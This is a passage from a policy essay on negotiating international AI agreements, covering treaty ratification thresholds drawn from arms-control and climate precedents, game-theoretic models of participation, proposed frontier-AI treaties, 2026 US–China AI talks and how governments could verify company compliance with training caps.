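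- The text mostly restates existing law. By Thursday, the draft provided for new rules only "where necessary".
- The substance disappears while the process survives. The final mandate has dates and a group of experts, but no reference to prohibitions or restrictions.
- The next stage also requires consensus, so a state that gives way now can block the result later.

None of these is proof by itself. Governments sometimes start with a weak framework convention on purpose and add detailed duties in later protocols. Changes are more worrying if they all go in the same direction and the objecting state offers nothing in return. Negotiators can test this by asking what that state would have to do differently the day after adoption. In Geneva, the only change for Russia and the United States was having to attend more meetings.

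Negotiators also benefit from writing down, before the last night of talks, the weakest text worth accepting and what they will do if the talks fall short of it. The 50 states that refused the cluster munitions protocol in 2011 could compare the draft with a treaty they already had. Supporters of an AI agreement could prepare a similar alternative by drafting their own text and finding a government willing to host separate talks.

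## Choosing whose ratification brings the agreement into force

Negotiators have to choose an entry-into-force threshold as well as a voting rule for adopting the text. A careless choice of threshold can give a veto to a state that opposed the treaty from the start.

| Kind of threshold | Example | Who gains a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Plain number | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): any 65 states | No single state |
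| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996): 44 listed states | Every state on the list |
| Share of an activity | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (1947): states with 85% of the negotiating countries' foreign trade | Any state with more than 15% |
| Combination | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | The three named states |

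Under a share rule, a state can gain a veto while a treaty is waiting for ratifications. If the treaty needs ratification by states that account for 55% of an activity, it can enter into force without the other 45%, so at first only a state with more than 45% can block it alone. Each refusal uses up part of that 45%, so a smaller state may then be able to block the treaty by refusing too.

### The test-ban treaties

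In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only those three countries had to ratify it for it to enter into force. They signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty could still achieve a lot without them, because the three countries that had to ratify it had carried out nearly all the tests up to then.

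The Partial Test Ban Treaty was also easier to ratify because it left out underground tests. Banning those would have required inspections on Soviet territory, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many. Both countries moved their testing underground and carried out hundreds more explosions.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and it cannot enter into force until all of them have ratified. Britain, China and Russia wanted the treaty to bind India, Pakistan and Israel, and a list based on reactors included all three without singling them out. India objected to the pressure, and because it was on the list, it could keep the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify.

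The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted the same status as the United States. It remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

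The treaty therefore needs all 44 ratifications to be in place at the same time. The longer the last few take, the more chances governments have to withdraw earlier ones, and withdrawing has few consequences for them because the treaty does not yet bind them. Every two years or so, the states that have ratified hold a conference to urge the others to do the same, but the conference cannot remove a state from the list of required states.

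Even so, the treaty has achieved a good deal. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna has built about 300 facilities to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, but from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea tested openly. The United States has, however, accused Russia and China of very small secret tests.

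It is hard to say how much the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has restrained testing, because the Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty was written. The clearest loss is in verification, because the treaty's organisation can't send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention was set to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, had not yet ratified when Hungary did.

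This put the US Senate under pressure. If it refused, the convention would take effect anyway, but the United States would have no seat on its governing body and no American inspectors, and members would restrict their trade in certain chemicals with the United States. Opponents wanted US ratification to wait until Russia had ratified. The Senate removed that condition and approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before the deadline. Russia ratified in November.

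In 1999, two years after approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That vote kept the treaty from taking effect anywhere, whereas rejecting the chemical weapons agreement would mainly have left the United States outside a working system. The ratification thresholds explain only part of the difference, since the US chemical industry supported the convention and Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. But the convention's fixed starting date gave supporters a reason to demand a vote that the Senate had put off in 1996.

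If the test ban had used the same threshold of 65, it would have entered into force in about 2001. Inspectors could then have visited suspected test sites in member states, but not in the United States, China or India. Britain and France would have given up testing permanently while some of their rivals remained free to test. The main argument for a demanding threshold is that a government may reject such terms if it would lose too much by going first.

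### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding emission limits for industrial countries only. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% of those emissions, Russia 17.4% and Japan 8.5%.

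At first, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol. Then President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, which used up 36.1 of the 45 percentage points of emissions that the rule allowed to be missing. That left 8.9 points, and Russia had nearly twice as many. Japan was just too small to block the protocol alone, but it could have done so together with Australia, which also refused to ratify. The 15 members of the EU could have blocked it too, but they were its strongest supporters, so its entry into force came to depend on Russia.

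Russia had little to lose from the limits because its industry had collapsed after 1990 and its emissions were far below its target. It expected to sell its unused allowances, but the American refusal had removed the largest likely buyer, so Russia looked for other benefits. In late 2001, governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for managing its forests. In May 2004, the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its work on Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after it was adopted.

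The threshold caused only part of that delay. Governments did not finish the detailed rules until late 2001, and many waited for them before ratifying. By the end of 2002, industrial countries with about 44% of the emissions had ratified. That was below the threshold, and waiting for Russia took almost two more years. The limits still applied from 2008 to 2012, so the delay left governments and companies about three years to prepare under a binding treaty, when they might have had five or more.

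The Paris Agreement of December 2015 also required ratification by 55 parties accounting for 55% of emissions, but it counted the whole world's emissions. China had about 20% of these and the United States 18%. If the United States had refused to ratify, countries with another 27% could also have stayed out without preventing the agreement from taking effect. China therefore would not have gained a veto, and no other country was close to having one.

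China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016. India and the EU followed within five weeks, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, four days before the US presidential election. The timing mattered because no party could give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and the notice took another year to take effect. When President Trump decided to leave, the United States could not do so before 4 November 2020.

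The United States could join so quickly because President Obama did not seek the Senate's approval. The Paris Agreement obliges each country to submit an emissions target and report on its progress, but not to meet the target. His administration argued that the president could accept such duties under existing law and the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. On the last evening of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. The organisers changed the word to "should" and called this a technical correction.

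The Paris Agreement gave up any legal duty to cut emissions by a particular amount, and its compliance committee cannot punish anyone. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time on the president's decision alone. Senate approval might not have prevented this, since presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved. Kyoto's limits were binding, but Canada was far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty. Paris therefore gave up less in practice than the legal difference suggests, but its approach would be hard to apply to a limit on AI training, because a company can't rely on its rivals to stay below a cap if their government has only promised to publish a target.

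### Barrett's case for high thresholds

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why states often want a demanding threshold. If a treaty bound each state as soon as it ratified, the first to join would bear the costs while the others benefited. A threshold, which Barrett calls a minimum participation level, prevents this by binding no state until enough others have ratified.

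Suppose ten states are considering a limit on AI development. Each state that accepts it pays 5, in lost revenue and slower research, and reduces the danger to all ten states, including itself, by an amount worth 2 to each. If all ten accept, each gets a benefit of 20 for a cost of 5. But a state that acts alone pays 5 for a benefit of 2. With k members:

member's net gain = 2k − 5

outsider's gain = 2k

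In an agreement with two members, each would lose 1, while in an agreement with three, each would gain 1, so no threshold below three makes sense. The table assumes that exactly the required number of states ratify.

| Ratifications required | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | Total for the ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 105 |
| 10 | 15 | No outsiders | 150 |

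With a threshold of three, ratifying is safe, but the treaty is unlikely to grow because a fourth state already gets 6 from outside and would get only 3 as a member. With a threshold of ten, no state can benefit from outside, because its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. Each state therefore ratifies, since it gets 15 if it does and 0 if it refuses.

This reasoning assumes that the other nine would give up if one state refused, but they could instead sign a new treaty among themselves and gain 13 each. A state that expects this will refuse, because it would get 18 from outside and only 15 as a member. A high ratification threshold is therefore not enough to prevent refusal if everyone knows that the others would go ahead with fewer members.

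The threat is more believable when one state matters far more than the rest. Suppose its limit supplies 16 of the 20 units of benefit that each state receives, but it gives up 18 units to comply. The other nine together supply the remaining 4 units and give up 5 each. The large state would lose 2 by acting alone, and if the nine went ahead without it, each would lose 1. If all ten join, the large state gains 2 and the others gain 15 each. The others then lose nothing by naming the large state in the threshold, because they would not want the treaty without it. But naming it puts that state in a strong position to ask for more, as Russia was under Kyoto, because it gains so little while the others gain so much.

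High thresholds fail when a state really prefers no treaty. If one of the ten equal states in the first example faced a burden of 25, it would refuse even if everyone else joined. A threshold of ten would then produce no treaty, while a threshold of nine would give each member 13. Negotiators can seldom measure these burdens, and a government that wants concessions has reason to exaggerate them. It is safest to require ratification by the states whose absence would make the treaty pointless for the others, and by only some of the rest.

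### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed only the EU's, along with 20 signatories that had not ratified. Even if four more ratifications had followed the next day, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027, so the convention cannot bind anyone in December 2026.

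The threshold is harder to reach than it looks because the EU is joining in place of its 27 member states. All 27 are Council of Europe members, as the Council of the European Union notes, but none can supply any of the three ratifications that must come from members. Those must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

Two of the wealthiest of the 15 are in no hurry to ratify. Asked in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 when the United Kingdom would ratify, a minister replied that the convention was flexible and gave states broad discretion, but gave no date (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, but consultation on the necessary law is scheduled for spring 2027, according to its federal communications office (Swiss OFCOM, *Artificial intelligence*), so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

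Barrett's problem of states waiting for each other probably isn't the main cause, because the convention requires little of its parties. The text (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence entirely and exempts national security activities on the understanding that they respect international law. It also exempts research, so a company could train a frontier model and use it only for its own experiments without the convention applying to most of that work.

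Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, uses interviews to trace how the largest exemptions came about. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules for public bodies and companies working for them, but not for the rest of the private sector. However, American officials wanted the rules to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. National security was left out because the European Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to agree to this.

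Many European governments accepted a weaker text because they thought wide participation mattered more. They also gave up little at home, since the EU's AI Act would bind their own companies anyway. The European Union has since declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies through that law, and Norway has also promised to apply them to private companies. The concessions helped win American support for the text, but the United States has not ratified it, and Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that it will under President Trump.

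The low threshold gives some influence to states that join early. Once the convention is in force, its parties have 12 months to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. The EU wants 27 votes under those rules. If there were only four other parties, it would hold 27 of the 31 votes, but any one of the four could block this by withholding its agreement. Hoxtell thinks some governments may ratify to have a say at this stage.

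States that took no part in drafting the convention, such as China, can join only by invitation, although Hoxtell describes it as open to any state. They can be invited only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party consents. Amendments also require acceptance by all the parties. Five ratifications can therefore bring the convention into force, but each state that joins gains a veto over amendments and invitations.

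### A threshold for a frontier AI treaty

A limit on frontier AI would be a much greater burden on its members than this convention is, so Barrett's argument applies more strongly. The United States would be reluctant to cap its companies' training runs while China's continued, and China would be equally reluctant. Requiring only a minimum number of ratifications would not reassure either country. Requiring both of them to ratify would, and it would add no real veto because the treaty could not work without them.

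The EU also belongs on the list for the three-party training cap. If the treaty were open to more states, negotiators could add "and any ten others" without naming them. The test ban shows the danger of a longer list, because any of the 44 states whose ratification it requires can keep it from taking effect, including some, such as Egypt, that have never had nuclear weapons. Hosting data centres is also a poor guide to which states are indispensable, since a country may host many and develop no frontier models.

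A threshold based on shares of AI computing power could easily give vetoes to the wrong states, though it might seem fairer than a list of named countries. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and everyone else the remaining 15%. If ratification by states with 55% of the total were enough, the United States could block the treaty but China could not, so the treaty could bind American companies while leaving Chinese ones free. Requiring both countries to ratify would take a threshold above 85%, and the other states could then block the treaty if they all refused together.

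If the agreement's entry into force depends on countries' shares of AI computing power, negotiators would also have to agree how to count them. An American company's data centre in the Gulf could count towards the United States or towards the country where it stands. Negotiators would have to fix the date of the figures too. Kyoto used emissions from 1990, so everyone could work out in advance which ratifications would be enough. A 2004 treaty on ships' ballast water used current shares of the world's merchant fleet, which kept changing. In late 2015, supporters thought they had passed the required 35%, but a recount put them slightly below it, and they had to wait until Finland joined the following September. Current shares of AI computing power would be harder to track, because it grows and moves much faster than merchant fleets do.

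Some parts of a treaty can start before the main limits. The 1947 trade agreement in the table never reached its 85% threshold, but governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. An AI treaty could let states exchange safety information and register large data centres as soon as five had ratified, while the cap on training runs would take effect only once the United States and China had ratified. An early start would suit duties that are useful even among a few states. It would be riskier for inspections, because a government might not want foreign inspectors in its data centres before its main rival had to admit them too.

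The treaty would also need a rule for what happens if one of the named states leaves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start. If the United States withdrew from an AI treaty, China could therefore remain bound by the cap until it also withdrew. A clause that suspended the cap whenever a named state left would prevent this, but it would also let either country end the cap for everyone by leaving.

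## Choosing who joins first: a few powers or all states

Negotiators must identify the states a treaty cannot work without and decide whether the others help write the rules or join afterward. If every state takes part from the start, the least ambitious governments can weaken the text, but states left out may refuse to follow rules they did not help make.

### The case for starting small

The best-known argument for starting with a few states is *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Larger agreements tend to be shallower, meaning that they change states' behaviour less. Downs and his co-authors argued that founders can reduce this problem by admitting the states most willing to cooperate first and the less willing later. In some circumstances, the agreement then stays deeper than one that included every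 state from the start.

The order in which states join can affect how ambitious an agreement is. Suppose seven states are negotiating on the earlier scale of AI policies from 0 to 10, with the existing policy again at 2. Three states most prefer 8. The other four most prefer 4, so they accept nothing above 6. If all seven negotiate by consensus, they can agree on 6 at most, but the three ambitious states agree on 8 if they start alone.

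Now suppose the four cautious states become more worried and prefer a limit of 6. If all seven had started together, the limit would stay at 6, because those four would veto any increase. If the three had started alone, the four would now join them, since 8 is closer to 6 than the existing policy is, but they could not then lower the limit because the founders would veto that. The same seven states, with the same preferences, therefore end up with a limit of 6 or 8 depending on who started. The founders' advantage depends on the consensus rule. If a simple majority could change the limit, the four newcomers would outvote the three founders and reduce it to 6.

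The European Union grew roughly this way. Six states founded its predecessor, the European Economic Community, in 1957. When Britain joined in 1973, it had to accept a common agricultural policy it had not helped design.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also began with a limited group. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it, and every UN member eventually joined. Many of the later members needed incentives to join. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of replacing the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

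A growing group may also become harder to steer, because each new member can gain a veto. Changing the EU's founding treaties now takes 27 national ratifications. This is a serious drawback for AI, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. A veto that stops newcomers from loosening a compute threshold would also stop the founders from tightening it. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join their proposed treaty, but very few to have a say in changing it.

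### The states left outside

Outsiders benefit from a limit on dangerous AI without restricting their own work, as in Barrett's example of ten states. They may also attract the work that members have banned. Suppose the members carry out 90% of frontier AI development and their treaty stops half of it. If none of the banned work moves, frontier development worldwide falls by 45%. If a third of the banned work moves to countries outside the treaty, the fall is only 30%, and the treaty's inspectors cannot check the work that moved.

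Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough estimates suggest that a treaty between the two countries would give them time to recruit other members but would not be enough by itself.

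Some of those members would be needed early because of what they make. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes most AI chips on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory the chips need. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore matter more to a limit on computation than many countries with larger AI industries.

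Legitimacy is a separate problem. States that had no say in a treaty may see it as a way for the leading powers to protect their advantage, as India has long complained about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot create duties for a state without its consent. Yet the draft by Scher and colleagues would let members act against outsiders trying to build superintelligence, first through sanctions and, in an emergency, through cyber or military attacks. Two governments cannot make such an attack lawful by agreeing to it, and the threat could make other countries less willing to join.

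The UN Security Council can bind every state with the consent of only a few. In 2004 it ordered all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. Some governments objected to the Council making general laws for everyone. Russia, Britain or France could also veto a similar order on AI.

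The political scientist Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that an agreement can add members without becoming shallower if it can set different obligations for different states. An AI treaty could do this to some extent. A country with no frontier developers might only have to report large clusters of AI chips, while the United States and China accepted inspections. But the same cap would have to apply everywhere, or developers would move to wherever it was highest.

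The bigger difficulty in applying Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's advice to AI is that the most willing states are not the ones that matter most. The willing states could begin soon, but they have few frontier developers. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, and neither country has offered to accept a cap. MIRI also proposes starting with a small group, but it chooses the founders for their power rather than their willingness, so the 1998 argument only partly supports its proposal.

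### What each AI proposal asks of governments

The MIRI draft needs the fewest consents because only the United States and China have to agree at the start. Other states would join later, without automatically getting a seat on the council those two run. Of the 22 clearances in the three-party example, 12 belong to these two countries. If each clearance independently has a 0.95 chance of being granted, the chance of getting all 12 is 0.54, compared with 0.32 for all 22. That probably overstates the improvement, because the EU is likely to be the most willing of the three, and leaving out a party that would have agreed anyway saves time but hardly changes the odds.

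MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the full draft at once. It suggests the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would agree on binding limits only after testing verification methods together. Each stage needs new approvals, but a failure at one stage would leave the earlier steps in place.

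*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more flexible "conditional" treaty, which would allow training above a compute threshold if the developer passed audits of its models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The number of approvals needed for a pause would depend on the network's voting rules. If every institute had to agree, any one of them could keep a dangerous project going, while allowing a single institute to order a pause would give each one a veto over the whole industry.

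The burden of proof matters as much as the vote. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe or regulators should have to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, development stops if the burden is on developers and continues if it is on regulators. The evidence will often be unclear, since the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

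Even people who support a treaty disagree about how much computing power should bring a model under it. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Some proposals would allow only a single international laboratory to build the most powerful models, and governments would have to agree on who would fund it, who would run it and who could use the results.

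Singapore has raised the possibility of a universal treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to call for a halt, but wanted testing before deployment, limits on autonomous systems and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards. He also said any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models.

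A framework convention is easier to start because it leaves the hardest duties for later. States adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992, the US Senate approved it that October, and it entered into force less than two years after its adoption. But the Kyoto Protocol's binding limits then needed a new set of approvals. The climate convention's members have also never agreed on a general voting rule, so they still make most decisions by consensus. Singapore's idea could have the same problem unless negotiators settled the voting rule first.

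In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), Huw Roberts and three co-authors argue for strengthening the existing institutions that deal with AI and improving coordination between them, rather than relying on a new one. They say that rivalry between states, poorly functioning international bodies and disagreement about priorities all stand in the way of a new institution. Their approach could begin without a new treaty, and one government's refusal would not stop work everywhere else. It is sensible for standards and shared research but much weaker for a cap on training, because no existing body can order an American or Chinese company to stop.

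| Proposal | Consent needed to start | Who could block later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | United States and China | Either of them |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Each state that joins, including in practice the United States and China | One institute or several, depending on the rule for ordering a pause |
| UN framework convention | Enough states to adopt the text and bring it into force | Any state if members decide by consensus; otherwise each state only for itself |
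| Stronger existing institutions (Roberts and co-authors) | Members of each institution, separately | Depends on the institution |

### The US–China talks

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

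The two governments began discussing AI again in 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that officials held the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation system in September during talks in the United States. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

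The agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement called it artificial intelligence throughout.

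It is also unclear whether the November round took place. About a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but does not mention a separate round of talks. Bessent did not mention one either when he described the trip to CNBC the next day.

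Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 nuclear promise, but neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how the other could check compliance.

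Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Three days earlier, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

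The two countries have agreed on part of the second of MIRI's stages. They have a channel on paper, but they have not announced that they will tell each other about major training runs or started to negotiate a limit on training. The talks are still useful, because a working channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### The United Nations and the willing states

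In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may inform governments through its reports but not tell them what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

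The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A majority could therefore create an advisory body despite American opposition, but it could not impose a training cap the same way, because General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for an international framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do most of the work. A year would be very short for negotiating a treaty with binding duties, but it might be enough to agree on a short political declaration or a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

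The states most interested in binding rules have begun to organise. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier AI instead of company self-regulation. Garekar reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed it, and that Singapore had joined the call. This is close to the group that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would start with. Its members could draft a treaty, test inspection methods and make AI companies meet common rules in their own markets, including the EU's, but they would need permission to inspect an American or Chinese data centre.

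China publicly supports both routes. In September, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States. A private arrangement between the two powers would be hard to reconcile with a central role for the UN, unless they promised to bring it to the UN later. The United States has shown more interest in bilateral talks than in the UN's panel. Either country could therefore already hold out over where to negotiate.

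### When two governments want different things

Limiting negotiations to fewer states does not bring those states' preferences closer together. On the scale from 0 to 10, suppose the US government most prefers the existing policy, at 2, and China most prefers 6. The United States will reject every change, so the win-set is empty even with only two veto players. China's real position may be less ambitious than 6. Xi's calls for human control have required little sacrifice from China so far, and a country that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to favour slowing it down.

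The two sides might still agree by trading one issue for another. Suppose mutual inspections would leave China better off by 3 and the United States worse off by 1, while a Chinese concession on trade would leave the United States better off by 2 and China worse off by 1. Each government would reject the proposal that hurts it, but accepting both would leave the United States better off by 1 and China by 2. Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks makes such a bargain easier to arrange, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

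The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that the political incentives for an international agreement will ever align. MIRI is more hopeful, arguing that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. The disagreement is partly about timing, because both governments have to be willing at once. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being willing in any given year. If one government's willingness is independent of the other's, the chance that both will be willing in the same year at least once in the next five years is 1 − 0.96^5, or 0.18. If the same events always make both willing together, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67.

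An accident that frightened both countries equally would therefore help much more than a change of opinion in one of them. But it could make agreement less likely if each blamed the other. Leicht may be right about ordinary political conditions, but that is a reason to have the text of an agreement ready before unusual ones arise.

People also disagree about how detailed a treaty's text must be before negotiations begin. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, disagrees with critics who want to see the details before they will support negotiating. There is some historical support for his position. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but states did not have a finished text until 1968. If governments had needed the inspection rules first, they might never have started negotiating.

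But some details decide whether a deal is possible at all, as the number of inspections did in the 1963 test-ban talks. For an AI treaty, those details are probably the level of the cap and what inspectors may see. Supporters can ask for negotiations without a full text, but they need some reason to think that the United States and China could agree on both.

Even after signing a treaty, the United States and China would each depend on the other's continued consent. In MIRI's draft, the council must act unanimously to approve short-notice inspections and decide disputes. Read literally, that would let either country block an inspection of its own data centres. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies to look for violations, and could leave with 12 months' notice if it thought the other was cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless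 three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, which avoids this problem. In a council of two, the equivalent rule would let an inspection proceed unless both members objected.

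## Getting companies and regulators to carry the agreement out

Even a treaty that the United States and China have both ratified depends on companies and regulators to carry it out. Most companies can only delay it, because governments can overrule them. A company can veto it if the state has no power to compel the company, if officials can't check the company's work without its help, or if the government won't sign without the company's support.

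### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It disabled them for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

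The department needed very few approvals to issue the order. It probably relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets it tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review.

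Companies may comply with a request once they know an order could follow. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The government may not be able to enforce a training cap in the same way. The order controlled who could use two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train new ones. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented and says it raises legal questions, so a longer dispute might have ended in court. China would also have little reason to trust a limit that one department could impose and lift within 18 days, so a cap that other countries could rely on would still need a law.

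### Checking what companies do

The power to compel a company has limited use if officials cannot tell whether the company has obeyed. To enforce a training cap, inspectors must work out what thousands of chips are doing, and developers know far more about that than governments do.

Scher and Thiergart compare several ways to check whether a company is complying. Inspectors could try to recognise a training run from a data centre's power consumption, but this would probably be difficult unless the company gave them temporary access to its code. They could rerun a sample of the company's declared work, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted with the company's secrets. Testing a finished model works only if inspectors can be sure it is the one the company really uses. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 still needed years of development.

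Some methods depend less on the developer's help. Inspectors could limit how quickly a group of chips exchanges data with the outside. A group of 128 chips could then still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not access to any code. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would also give inspectors information that the company's management did not control. If negotiators choose methods like these before the treaty starts, developers will be less able to block it in practice by withholding help.

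### How companies kept earlier promises

A government could avoid new laws by relying on companies' promises, but companies' record of keeping them is mixed so far. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company used outside testers to look for dangerous behaviour, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

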